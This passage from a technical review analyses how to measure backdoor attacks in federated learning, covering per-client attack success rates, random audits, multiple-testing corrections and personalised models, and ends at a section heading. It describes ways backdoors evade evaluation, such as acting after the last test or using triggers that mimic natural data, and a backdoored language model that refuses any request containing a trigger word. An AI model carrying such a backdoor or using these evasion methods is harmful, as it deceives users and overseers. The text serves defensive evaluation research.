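The score can help identify a defence that stops the backdoor but makes the model much less accurate. On FEMNIST, RobustLR reduced the fixed patch's ASR to 0.2%, but a model trained with it was only 27.9% accurate even without an attack, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Putting BackFed's figures into the formula gives RobustLR a score of 44%, lower than the 48% for plain averaging, even though plain averaging had an ASR of 65.2%.

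However, the score can also hide a working backdoor when the task is hard. Yu and colleagues' model for predicting the next word in Reddit posts was right only about 23% of the time even without an attack, so no defence could score much above 37%. Their own defence scored 36.7% with an ASR of 0%. RobustLR scored only three points lower, at 33.7%, even though its ASR was 35.8%.

### One victim among a thousand

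All these measures describe one model and one set of test inputs. An evaluator could instead test each client's model separately and average the results, but the average would still hide a single victim. Suppose there are 1,000 clients, one with an ASR of 99% and 999 with the 1% that a clean model would have:

$$\frac{1 \times 99\% + 999 \times 1\%}{1000} = 1.098\%$$

The attack has raised the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each client contributed ten triggered inputs, the evaluator would expect about 110 successes out of 10,000 instead of 100. Chance alone makes that count vary by about ten in either direction, so the result would look normal.

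The other measures have the same problem if the evaluator calculates them from this mean. At a main-task accuracy of 80%, the defence score would fall only from 88.49% to 88.45%. The lifespan would be 0 however long the backdoor lasted, because the mean ASR would stay below 50% unless at least half of the clients were victims.

A single victim affects the average much more in a small network. Among five clients, the number in three of the *Sniper Backdoor* experiments, one victim at 99% would raise the mean to 20.6%. An attack that would be obvious from the average in the laboratory could therefore go unnoticed among thousands of phones.

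Averaging over clients dilutes a drop in main-task accuracy just as easily. If an attack lowered one client's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the mean over 1,000 clients would fall by only 0.03 percentage points.

### Clients below the average

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six common pitfalls, one of which is reporting only global metrics. Only two of the 50 papers evaluated clients individually.

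In one experiment, 300 FEMNIST writers served as clients, and a model trained on their handwriting reached a global accuracy of 82% without an attack. The clients' own accuracies were scattered around that figure. With 60 malicious clients and the trimmed mean as the server's defence, global accuracy fell to 66%, and most clients' accuracies were below that. One possible reason is that a pooled accuracy gives equal weight to each image rather than each client, so a few writers with many easily read characters can raise it.

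Khan and colleagues also tested FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, and it raised global accuracy to 74%. When the server misclassified some clients as honest or malicious, most clients' accuracy was again below the global figure. When it misclassified half of each group, every client was below both the 74% and the 66%. A reader who saw only the global accuracy after the repair would not know that the repair could leave every client worse off.

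This attack was meant to lower accuracy on all inputs and had no trigger or target class, so the experiment supports the point about backdoors only by analogy. It shows that a global figure can misrepresent most clients, but not that it conceals a high ASR on one of them. Lai and colleagues ranked honest clients by how well a backdoor worked on them, which is more direct evidence.

### Would a random audit find the victim?

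Testing every client may be too expensive, so an evaluator might check a random sample. If 50 of the 1,000 clients are in the sample and there is one victim, the chance of including it is 50/1,000, or 5%. With ten victims, the chance of including at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{990}{50}}{\binom{1000}{50}} \approx 40\%$$

The fraction is the probability that all 50 clients checked are among the 990 unaffected ones. If there were only one victim, the evaluator would have to check 950 clients to have a 95% chance of including it. With ten victims, checking about 260 would be enough.

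Repeating the audit helps if each audit draws a new sample. After 20 audits of 50 clients each, there is a 64% chance that a lone victim has been sampled at least once. But this assumes that the backdoor is present throughout training, and an attacker who waits until training is nearly over will escape most of the audits.

An evaluation that includes the victim can still miss the backdoor. If the evaluator averages the 50 results, one client at 99% and 49 at 1% give a mean of 2.96%, which could pass for an ordinary error rate. To detect the backdoor, the evaluator has to look at each client's result separately and have the right trigger.

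### Tests that cannot register the backdoor

Often, unlike in the cases above, the data don't include the victim's result, because the evaluator tests a different model. In BackFed, the server runs the ASR test on the global model. If a malicious server keeps a clean model and sends an altered copy to one client, as in *Sniper Backdoor*, a test of the server's model will return the clean baseline however many triggered inputs the evaluator tries. Personalisation also makes a client's model differ from the one tested, even if the server is honest.

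Even a test on the right model can miss the backdoor if the test set lacks the victim's kind of input. Chen and colleagues pool test data from all clients to evaluate the global model, and *STAIN-FL* uses a global test set for clean accuracy. An evaluator who knows that the trigger is a patch can add it to any image in such a set. But testing a backdoor that targets one person's handwriting requires samples from that person, because their handwriting can't be added to someone else's digit.

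The digit experiment by Sun and colleagues uses about 338,000 images. If about a tenth of one person's images are 7s, a backdoor targeting that person's 7s affects ten images. In a test set with the same make-up, misclassifying all ten would lower main-task accuracy by 0.003 percentage points. If the evaluator counted everyone's 7s as triggered, the attack would add only 0.03 percentage points to the attack success rate (ASR).

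Khan and colleagues showed a milder form of this effect with classes instead of people. They removed 90% of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 71% for the balanced data, but the mean of the ten per-class accuracies was only 52%. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48% and the per-class mean was 27%. Overall accuracy stayed higher because the model was still fairly good at the tenth class, which made up over half of the data.

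The evaluator also needs the trigger, which researchers know only because they built the attack. A bank that guesses the wrong trigger will measure roughly the same ASR as on a clean model. Outside the laboratory, a low ASR is therefore evidence only about the triggers tested.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can still monitor main-task accuracy, but the attacker has tried to preserve it. *STAIN-FL* calls an attack stealthy if it lowers clean accuracy by less than 5%, a limit that allows for natural fluctuations of 2% to 3% when clients' data differ. An attack that lowered accuracy by one point would be indistinguishable from those fluctuations even if the defender measured the victim's model directly.

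Finally, the attacker can act after the last test, as the server did in the advertising attack by Zhu and colleagues. The ASR recorded during training would then show no sign of the backdoor, and neither would any mean, peak or spread calculated from it.

An attack in the final round is almost as hard to see in an average over time. Suppose training lasts 500 rounds and the evaluator somehow has the victim's copy from each of the last 50. If the ASR is 1% in 49 of them and 99% in the last, the BSA is again only 2.96%. The BSV, at nearly 14 points, is a better warning sign. Chen and colleagues have good reason to distrust a single final reading when a backdoor comes and goes in the global model. But if a client keeps using the last copy it received, the ASR of that copy determines the harm, and averaging it with the ASRs of 49 harmless copies conceals the attack.

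## Which measures show which clients are affected, and how badly?

To find a backdoor that affects only a few clients, an evaluator has to calculate the attack success rate (ASR) for each client and look at how the results are spread, because one victim barely changes the mean. In a live system, the clients have to run these tests and report the results, although the reports may reveal private information. Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* that the server has no access to the clients' data and that, in many settings, it is unrealistic to assume the server has its own test set.

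### One client's ASR, compared with a clean model's

For client $i$, the per-client ASR and its excess over the clean baseline are

$$a_i = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}_i|}\sum_{x \in \tilde{D}_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x)=\tau\big], \qquad e_i = a_i - b_i$$

$f_i$ is the model client $i$ uses, and $\tilde{D}_i$ is the client's test inputs with the trigger added, excluding any whose correct label is already the target class $\tau$. The baseline $b_i$ is the share of these inputs that a model trained without the attack assigns to the target class. If a bank's model approves 27 of 30 triggered loan applications that it should refuse, and a clean model approves 3 of them, the ASR is 90%, the baseline is 10% and the excess is 80 percentage points.

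The baseline matters most when the ASR is low. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants who fine-tune a language model together by exchanging updates with their neighbours instead of a server. One participant plants a backdoor that makes the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. With the paper's defence in place, the ASR among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%. An idealised defence that excluded only the attacker left almost the same rate, and the largest difference between the two was three refusals in 540 responses. Clean models sometimes refuse requests too, so an ASR this low need not mean that part of the backdoor remains.

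A low ASR can also mean that the model is bad at its task. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tests defences for network intrusion detection models, plain averaging had a low ASR on one data set because the classifier was weak, not because it resisted the attack. An evaluator should therefore report each client's main-task accuracy next to its ASR.

The excess is the most direct measure of how badly a backdoor affects one client, but calculating it requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison. A researcher can produce the clean model by repeating the training without the attacker, but a real client would have to use an older model that it trusts or one trained only on its own data. Either model's mistakes might differ from the current model's for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

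### How many clients are affected, and how bad is the worst case?

One way to summarise many clients is to report the share of honest clients whose ASR is above a threshold $c$:

$$S(c) = \frac{\#\{i \in H : a_i > c\}}{|H|}$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients. When Lai and colleagues reported an ASR above 70% on 15% of honest clients, they were using this measure. It gives the size of the affected group, but not which clients are in it or how far above the threshold they are. A client at 71% and one at 100% count the same, and a client at 69% does not count at all. Reporting the share at several thresholds reduces this problem.

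Percentiles don't require a threshold. If the 95th percentile of the per-client ASR is 80%, about one client in twenty has an ASR of 80% or more. However, a percentile can miss a group of victims no larger than the share of clients above it. If ten of 1,000 clients are victims with an ASR of 99%, the 99th percentile stays at the clean baseline, because it is the ASR of the client ranked 990th from the bottom.

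The ASR of the worst-affected honest client reveals even a single victim, if the evaluator tests that client. In one experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the worst-affected honest participant reached an ASR of 78% by the last round, while the attacker's neighbours averaged 48% over the last three rounds. For the first twelve rounds, even the worst-affected participant's ASR stayed close to the ASR in a run without an attacker, so an early test would have shown little.

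The worst client's result needs its own baseline because the highest of many results is usually above the average even when nothing is wrong. When the idealised defence excluded the attacker, the neighbours' mean ASR was at most 1.7%, but Biswas and colleagues give a limit of 10% for the worst honest participant.

The same approach works for accuracy. *iFedAvg* (Roschewitz, Corinzia and colleagues, 2021) reported accuracy for the worst-performing client as well as the mean, because a client would be unlikely to join if the shared model were worse than one it could train alone. The data included patient records from Ebola treatment centres in three West African countries. A hospital deciding whether to join such a project would care more about the model's accuracy on its own patients than about the average.

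### Separating attackers, victims and bystanders

An average over all clients can include the attacker's own clients, whose models may have a very high ASR because they trained on poisoned data. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Bkd-FedGNN*, separated them in a benchmark for models that classify graphs, such as molecules, or single nodes in a graph, such as papers in a citation network. If $M$ of the $K$ clients are malicious, the two measures are

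$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{mal}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in C_{\text{mal}}} a_i, \qquad \mathrm{TASR} = \frac{1}{K-M}\sum_{i \in H} a_i$$

where $C_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of malicious clients and TASR stands for transferred attack success rate. (The benchmark's printed condition for TASR, $1 \le K < M$, has the inequality backwards, since there must be at least one honest client.)

In the benchmark's examples, the transferred ASR was 24.52% for node classification and 61.86% for graph classification. But on the malicious clients, most attacks on node classification had an ASR above 90%, while no attack on graph classification exceeded 82.24%. An evaluator who looked only at the malicious clients would have concluded that node classification was the more dangerous case for all clients.

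The transferred ASR is still an average. Liu and colleagues used five clients, by default one malicious and four honest. A mean of 24.52% could come from four honest clients that each have an ASR of about 25%, or from one at 98% and three at zero, and only the second pattern would look like a backdoor aimed at one client.

For an attack with intended victims, the ASR gap measures selectivity:

$$G = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|H \setminus V|}\sum_{i \in H \setminus V} a_i$$

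Here $V$ is the set of intended victims and $H \setminus V$ is all other honest clients. If the victims average an ASR of 99% and the others average 1%, the gap is 98 points. A gap near zero means that the attack was not selective, but it could have affected everyone or nobody, so the evaluator should also report the two averages. The second average can be low even when one client outside the intended group has a high ASR, so it is useful to include the worst-affected client in that group too.

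Yan and colleagues' attack on recommendations shows how this works with exposure ratios instead of ASRs. On the Steam game data, every target user saw the promoted item in both the top five and the top ten, but the gap was 93.7 points for the top five and 42.3 for the top ten.

The gap works well for measuring attacks like the one by Abad and colleagues, in which the victim is known and every other client is supposed to have a clean model. The gap would narrow if the backdoor spread to the other clients in later rounds.

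If a backdoor in the shared model affects some clients more than others, there may be no intended victims, and so no gap between victims and other clients to calculate. The share of clients above a threshold, the upper percentiles and the worst client describe this case better. Labeling the worst-affected clients "victims" after seeing the results would be a mistake, because chance alone would then produce a gap.

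When a backdoor in a shared model affects one person's inputs, an evaluator has to compare the model's results on those inputs with its results on other people's. In the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues, an evaluator could calculate the share of the targeted writer's 7s that the model classifies as 1s and subtract the average share for other writers. If the targeted person is not a client, the evaluator has to separate that person's records from the rest of a client's data, because the client's overall ASR could hide the backdoor's effect on those records.

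### Who was most affected by CollaPois?

Lai and colleagues call their attack CollaPois. The malicious clients share a model that the attacker has backdoored in advance, and they all push the global model towards it. Lai and colleagues tested the attack on tweets sorted by sentiment, with 5,600 clients and more than a million examples, and on FEMNIST's handwritten characters, with 3,400 clients and 805,263 images. The attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the clients. (Lai and colleagues equate 0.5% on FEMNIST with 7 clients, but 0.5% of 3,400 is 17.)

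With 1% of clients malicious, the mean ASR was 83.33% when the clients' data were very different (α = 0.01) and 79.89% when they were nearly alike (α = 100). The means differ by only 3.4 points, but Lai and colleagues found that ASRs varied more between clients when the data were more diverse, because some clients resembled the malicious ones and others were isolated from them.

To find the worst-affected clients, they gave each honest client a score equal to its main-task accuracy plus its ASR:

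$$\mathrm{score}_i = \mathrm{ACC}_i + a_i$$

They then sorted the clients by score and divided them into four groups. The results for FEMNIST were:

| Group, by score | Share of honest clients | Mean ASR | Similarity to the attacker's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 98.49% | 0.95 |
| Rest of the top 25% | 24% | 67.11% | 0.91 |
| Rest of the top half | 25% | 58.21% | 0.90 |
| Bottom half | 50% | 31.60% | 0.85 |

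Weighting each group by its size gives the mean for all honest clients:

$$0.01 \times 98.49 + 0.24 \times 67.11 + 0.25 \times 58.21 + 0.50 \times 31.60 \approx 47.4\%$$

The backdoor almost always works on the top 1% of clients, but fails more than two times in three on the bottom half. A reader given only the 47% figure might think it works about half the time.

The attack still worked well on the worst-affected clients when the attacker controlled fewer clients. Across both data sets and several training methods and defences, the ASR for the most affected quarter of clients averaged 86.12% when 0.5% of all clients were malicious and 74.65% when 0.1% were. The backdoor also lasted, with the ASR falling by only about 1% over 40 rounds.

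None of the four defences tested with ordinary averaging was satisfactory. The ASR still reached as high as 89.02% with differential privacy and 91.60% with norm bounding. Krum and the robust learning rate (RLR) stopped more of the attack, but reduced main-task accuracy by an average of 24.93% and 61.53%, respectively. With only 0.1% of clients malicious, differential privacy and norm bounding reduced the ASR on FEMNIST to 4.55%, but accuracy fell by 23.83%.

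On FEMNIST, a personalised training method called MetaFed kept accuracy high and the mean ASR fairly low when combined with differential privacy or norm bounding. But Lai and colleagues still counted more than 60% of honest clients as compromised, so these combinations look better when judged by the mean ASR than by the number of clients compromised.

### Does similarity to the attacker explain the risk?

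The similarity in the table compares how the labels are distributed in a client's data and in the data that the attacker used to train the backdoored model. Lai and colleagues first make each distribution cumulative. If a client has 5 examples of class 0, 3 of class 1 and 2 of class 2, its cumulative counts are (5, 8, 10). They then calculate the cosine similarity between the client's list $u$ and the attacker's list $v$:

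$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions. The group averages rank in the same order as the ASRs, which fits Lai and colleagues' explanation that similar data lead to similar updates. This comparison doesn't test the explanation directly, because the table covers labels rather than updates.

Cumulative counts also make the result depend on the order of the classes, which is arbitrary for handwritten characters. Suppose the attacker has equal numbers of the ten digits, while one client has only 0s, another only 4s and a third only 9s. The three clients' data are equally one-sided, but their similarities to the attacker's data are 0.89, 0.94 and 0.51. Reordering the digits would change which client appears to be most at risk. With ordinary label counts, all three would score the same. Repeating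 the analysis with those counts would show whether the pattern depends on using cumulative counts.

### Would a clean model produce similar groups?

Ranking clients by a result and then reporting that same result for the top group makes the group look worse than it is. Some clients will be in that group partly because they happened to have test inputs on which the attack easily succeeds. In this experiment, FEMNIST clients had an average of about 237 images each, and Lai and colleagues set aside 15% of them, or about 35 per client, for testing.

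If every client had a true ASR of 47.4% and 35 test inputs, sorting them by measured ASR into groups of the same sizes as before would produce group averages of about 70%, 58%, 50% and 41% by chance alone. The observed averages range from 98% to 32%, so random variation between test sets of this size probably does not explain the whole difference. It could still explain a good part of it, particularly if many clients had fewer inputs than average.

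The baseline has a more serious problem. As printed, the ASR formula in Lai and colleagues' paper counts every triggered test input, including those whose correct label is already the target class, which was class 0 in these experiments. A client with only class 0 examples would therefore have an ASR of 100% on a perfect model with no backdoor. Its accuracy would also be 100%, giving it the highest possible score.

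This matters most when clients have very different data. The tweets are labeled either positive or negative, so at α = 0.01 nearly every client would have tweets with almost all the same label. If Lai and colleagues implemented the formula as printed, a perfect clean model would have an ASR near 100% on roughly half of the clients and near 0% on the rest. The groups could then partly reflect which clients had examples of the target class.

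Adding accuracy to ASR also mixes two things. A client with 95% accuracy and 60% ASR scores 155, while one with 70% accuracy and 80% ASR scores 150, so the first ranks higher even though the backdoor works better on the second. The score makes sense for an attacker, who wants the model to seem normal and still respond to the trigger, but excess ASR ranks the harm to clients better.

A fairer test would leave out inputs from the target class and apply the same ranking to a clean model. If 1,000 clean clients each had a true ASR of 1% and 30 test inputs, the top 1% would have a measured ASR of about 8% by chance. An evaluator could also choose the groups using half of each client's inputs and measure ASR on the other half, so that chance results would not carry over.

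### How much can 30 test inputs show?

A client with few test inputs can't rule out a weak backdoor. If the true ASR is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent triggered inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest ASR that is still compatible with this result at the one-sided 95% level is the value of $p$ that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 inputs, $p$ is 9.5%. A client that sees no successes in 30 attempts therefore can't exclude an ASR of nearly 10%.

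| Triggered inputs, none successful | Highest ASR not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The ten-input row roughly matches the situation of a targeted writer in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because each person contributed about ten 7s. In *iFedAvg*, Roschewitz and colleagues set aside a third of each client's data or at least 100 examples, enough to lower the limit to about 3% if all the examples were suitable for triggering.

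A client's measured accuracy also depends on which test inputs it uses. In *A Practical Recipe for Federated Learning Under Statistical Heterogeneity Experimental Design*, Morafah, Wang and Lin (2023) found that clients' accuracy changed with the percentage of their local test data used, because a small selection may happen to be easy or hard. They recommend using all of each client's local test data.

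A measured ASR above zero is also uncertain. If the attack succeeds on 3 of 30 inputs, the measured ASR is 10%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is 2.8%. These limits come from the exact binomial distribution. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error is inaccurate when the rate is near zero, and with no successes it gives an interval of zero width.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. Four aircraft operators train a model together, and the backdoor makes it overlook engine faults when a temperature sensor reads unusually low. With Krum as the defence, the mean ASR over five training runs was 6.4%, with a 95% interval from −6% to 19%. Mitra and colleagues cut the interval off at zero and attribute the negative values to the approximation. The ASR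 was exactly 0% in two of the five runs, so listing all five results would be more informative than the interval.

Adding test inputs does not remove variation between training runs. In *When Does Trust Help?*, one defence's mean ASR was 36% over three runs and 48% over six. On another data set, a difference between defences was statistically significant after three runs but not after six. A client may therefore look badly affected in one run because of chance in which updates the server combined and in what order.

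### Testing a thousand clients at once

Suppose an evaluator tests whether each of 1,000 clients has a higher attack success rate than its clean baseline, and flags those whose result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If all the clients have clean models, the evaluator will still flag about 50 of them.

The exact number of false alarms depends on the test, because successes come in whole numbers. With 30 inputs and a baseline of 1%, flagging every client with at least one success would give about 260 false alarms. Requiring two successes would reduce this to about 36. An evaluator looking for one victim would still have to distinguish it from those false alarms.

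The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 clients, it becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{1000} = 0.00005$$

for each client. The chance of even one false alarm among all 1,000 is then at most 5%. This remains true when the clients' results are related, which they will be if the clients share a model. In the example with a 1% baseline, a client now needs at least 5 successes in 30.

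The test would still flag a victim with an ASR of 99% almost every time, but it would miss weaker backdoors more often. It would detect a true ASR of 20% about three times in four, and a true ASR of 10% less than one time in five. More test inputs for each client would make weaker backdoors easier to detect.

If the evaluator names the intended victim before looking at the results, there is only one test and no correction is needed. The same is true of a bank that tests only its own model. But if 1,000 banks each do this and announce any p-value below 5%, the network will again have about 50 false alarms.

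### A worked example with ten clients

The invented results below show all the measures together. Client 1 is the intended victim, client 10 is malicious, and the others are honest bystanders. Each client has 30 triggered inputs, none from the target class. We assume the baselines are known exactly.

| Client | Accuracy | Clean baseline | Successes in 30 | ASR | Excess (points) | Accuracy + ASR |
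|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (victim) | 90% | 2% | 29 | 96.7% | 94.7 | 186.7 |
| 2 | 62% | 2% | 12 | 40.0% | 38.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 85% | 20% | 6 | 20.0% | 0.0 | 105.0 |
| 4 | 96% | 2% | 3 | 10.0% | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| 5 | 93% | 2% | 1 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 96.3 |
| 6 | 94% | 2% | 0 | 0.0% | −2.0 | 94.0 |
| 7 | 95% | 2% | 1 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 92% | 2% | 0 | 0.0% | −2.0 | 92.0 |
| 9 | 91% | 2% | 2 | 6.7% | 4.7 | 97.7 |
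| 10 (malicious) | 90% | 2% | 30 | 100.0% | 98.0 | not ranked |

From these results, the summary measures are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean ASR, all ten clients | 28.0% |
| ASR on the malicious client | 100.0% |
| Transferred ASR: mean of the nine honest clients | 20.0% |
| Mean excess, honest clients | 16.0 points |
| Median ASR, honest clients | 6.7% |
| 75th percentile, honest clients | 20.0% |
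| Worst honest client | 96.7% |
| Honest clients with an ASR above 50% | 1 of 9 |
| Honest clients more than 15 points above baseline | 2 of 9 |
| ASR gap: 96.7% minus the other honest clients' mean of 10.4% | 86.3 points |
| Gap after subtracting each client's baseline | 88.5 points |
| Honest clients flagged at the 5% level, uncorrected | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Honest clients flagged with the Bonferroni correction | 1 and 2 |

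The transferred ASR of 20% applies only to client 3, whose model has no backdoor effect. Its clean model makes the same mistake equally often, perhaps because the client's ordinary inputs resemble the target class. With only nine honest clients, the 90th percentile would equal the worst client's value, so the table gives the 75th instead.

The large gap correctly indicates that the attack was selective, but it doesn't show the damage to client 2, whose ASR is 38 points above its baseline. Ranking clients by this excess puts client 2 second. Lai and colleagues' score would rank it only fourth, behind clients 3 and 4, because its accuracy is low.

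Client 4 is the doubtful case. With a baseline of 2%, three or more successes in 30 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% level. But eight of the nine honest clients have that baseline, and if all eight were clean, the chance that at least one would have three or more successes is about one in six. The Bonferroni limit for nine tests is 0.56%, so a client with a 2% baseline needs at least four successes to be flagged. Settling the question would require testing client 4 on more triggered inputs. With 300 inputs and an ASR still at 10%, it would have about 30 successes, compared with about 6 for a clean model.

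## What must be measured when each client has its own model?

The per-client attack success rate (ASR) describes the model a client uses, but a client with a personalised model goes through several versions of it. The client receives shared parameters from the server, combines them with its own, and may keep training after the last round. A backdoor that works well at one stage can work badly at the next. An ASR therefore means little unless the evaluator reports which version they tested, on whose inputs, and whether the client had finished adapting it.

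### What stays with the client

The simplest kind of personalisation is fine-tuning, in which a client trains the finished global model a little longer on its own data. The client's model therefore starts with any backdoor in the global model intact. An honest client has no examples containing the trigger, so fine-tuning does nothing to maintain the backdoor and may overwrite it. But the backdoor could also survive, because the client's data doesn't train the model to ignore the trigger either.

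Other methods give the client a separate model and penalise it for drifting from the global one. A common form is

$$\min_{\theta_i}\; L_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_g \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the client's parameters, $\theta_g$ is the global model's, $L_i$ is the error on the client's data and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the client's data alone would put a parameter at 1 and the global model has it at 3. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $\mu$ is 1, the client settles on 2. The penalty pulls the client towards whatever the global model contains, useful or malicious.

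A client can also share some layers and keep the rest private. With FedRep, clients share the layers that extract features from an input, and each keeps its own head, the final part that turns features into a prediction. With FedBN, they share everything except the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network to suit the client's data. A backdoor in the shared layers can then fail because the private layers don't respond to it. Under FedRep the server has no trained head, so it could not calculate the ASR of any client's model even if it knew the trigger.

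### The belief that personalisation protects

Researchers used to think that these methods protected clients. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that personalised models diverge from one another, which dilutes the malicious updates and keeps the backdoor from spreading. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Zeyu Qin and others in which sharing only part of the model kept the ASR of existing attacks below 30%.

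Fan and colleagues then investigated why those attacks failed. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and measured the ASR on both the global and the personalised models. These are their results for Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters that training changes little:

| Penalty method | Global model | Personalised models | Personalised models, penalty removed |
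|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 94.08% | 71.30% | 13.99% |
| Ditto | 95.02% | 69.00% | 10.20% |
| pFedMe | 90.26% | 77.90% | 10.86% |

Testing only the global model would overstate the harm to the average client by 12 to 26 percentage points. Without the penalty, nothing ties a client's model to the global one, so the attack success rate (ASR) is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. But the penalty also lets the client benefit from other clients' data, so weakening it would remove some of the reason for taking part.

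For methods with private layers, Fan and colleagues froze the shared layers and trained the private ones for 15 steps on ordinary and triggered images. Neurotoxin's ASR rose from 59.48% to 96.89% with FedBN and from 28.41% to 98.72% with FedRep. In a control that started from models trained without an attacker, ASR stayed near 10%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the shared layers already contained the backdoor but the private layers had not learned to act on it. The control is convincing only if its 15 steps also included triggered images. According to the main text they did, but according to the appendix the control used only clean data.

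A low ASR on a personalised model is therefore weak evidence that the shared layers are clean. This matters if a client later changes its private layers. FedPAC, for example, builds each client's head from several clients' heads, and the Neurotoxin attack reached an ASR of 82.10% against it. Malicious clients' heads in the mixture might explain that result, although five other attacks reached only 16% to 63% against FedPAC.

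### How much of a backdoor survives local adaptation?

Dividing the ASR after local adaptation by the ASR before it gives a survival ratio for client $i$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{a_i^{\text{after}}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}$$

Both measurements should use the same triggered inputs. Lifespan counts rounds of further federated training, while this ratio covers training that a client does alone.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned personalised models on clients' own clean data for up to 45 steps. With FedBN, Neurotoxin's mean ASR fell from 59.48% to 18.35%, a ratio of 18.35 / 59.48 = 0.31. The table gives the same ratio for their other results.

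| Attack | Method | ASR before | ASR after 45 steps | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | FedBN | 59.48% | 18.35% | 0.31 |
| LF-Attack | FedBN | 44.55% | 18.69% | 0.42 |
| Bad-PFL | FedBN | 82.22% | 80.12% | 0.97 |
| Neurotoxin | FedRep | 28.41% | 16.24% | 0.57 |
| LF-Attack | FedRep | 12.82% | 11.82% | 0.92 |
| Bad-PFL | FedRep | 97.95% | 97.01% | 0.99 |

LF-Attack, which concentrates on the layers that matter most to a backdoor, barely worked with FedRep in the first place, yet its ratio of 0.92 makes it look durable. The ratio should therefore be reported with both ASRs, and preferably with the clean baseline too. If a clean model had an ASR of 10%, then removing Neurotoxin's backdoor completely under FedBN would still leave a ratio of 0.17. Subtracting that baseline from both measurements gives 8.35 / 49.48, also about 0.17, so fine-tuning removed about five-sixths of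 the backdoor's effect, rather than the two-thirds implied by the plain ratio.

The "before" models in this table were already personalised, so a study that starts measuring there leaves out any effect the backdoor lost when the global model was first personalised. The ratios also come from averages over clients, so they don't show whether every client lost a similar share of the backdoor's effect.

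### Triggers that resemble ordinary data

Bad-PFL, the attack in the table with ratios near 1, adds a faint pattern to each image that imitates natural features of the target class and obscures those of the true class. The pattern differs from image to image. Models of clients with ordinary examples of the target class learn to recognise such features anyway, so fine-tuning on clean data does not train the model to ignore them. Fan and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds, with ten clients chosen at random in each. The mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was at least 82% under every personalisation method they tried. With FedRep, the six older attacks had ASRs between 13% and 28%. When clients reset their models' heads and retrained them on their own data, Bad-PFL's ASR was still 88.82%.

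This design makes the clean baseline essential, but Fan and colleagues do not report one. Dao and colleagues found that other optimised triggers worked up to 60% of the time on unpoisoned models. Bad-PFL's trigger might do the same, and its ASR still reached 94.01% when only one client in 100 was malicious. A survival ratio of 0.97 could therefore mean that the backdoor withstood fine-tuning, or that the trigger would have worked almost as well without a backdoor. The affected client sees the same wrong predictions in either case, but excluding the malicious clients would help only in the first.

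DCInject changes an image's overall frequency pattern, including the component that sets its average brightness, instead of adding a patch in one place. Birhan and colleagues tested it with FedBN for 400 rounds, again with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, DCInject's ASR was 96.83% ± 2.36, compared with 91.59% ± 8.52 for Bad-PFL. On CIFAR-100, Bad-PFL's ASR was slightly higher, at 98.18% compared with 96.76% for DCInject.

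BadNet, an old attack with a simple trigger, gave the most surprising result in that comparison, with an ASR of 94.91% on CIFAR-10. It should have failed if personalisation with FedBN protected clients in general. Fan and colleagues tested six attacks with artificial triggers under FedBN, using the same number of clients, spread of data, type of network and number of local training steps, and found ASRs of only 28% to 59%. Neither paper explains the difference. It may come from details such as the trigger's size. If so, the earlier belief that personalisation protects clients rested partly on how researchers had configured the attacks.

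Birhan and colleagues also applied I-BAU, a defence that tries to remove the backdoor from a trained model by unlearning. The survival ratios here measure how well the backdoor withstands deliberate repair, which is a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning.

| Network | Attack | ASR before I-BAU | ASR after | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | DCInject, adaptive version | 98.20% | 90.30% | 0.92 |
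| VGG-16 | BadNet | 98.24% | 58.56% | 0.60 |
| ResNet-10 | DCInject, adaptive version | 99.06% | 66.38% | 0.67 |
| ResNet-10 | BadNet | 98.12% | 9.52% | 0.10 |

The abstract gives only the VGG-16 figures. On ResNet-10, the network used in the main experiments, the same version of DCInject lost a third of its effect. A simpler version did better on ResNet-10, at 88.76% after the repair, but worse on VGG-16, at 75.10%. The network, as well as the trigger, evidently affects how much of DCInject's effect remains after the repair.

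### When clients share only class averages

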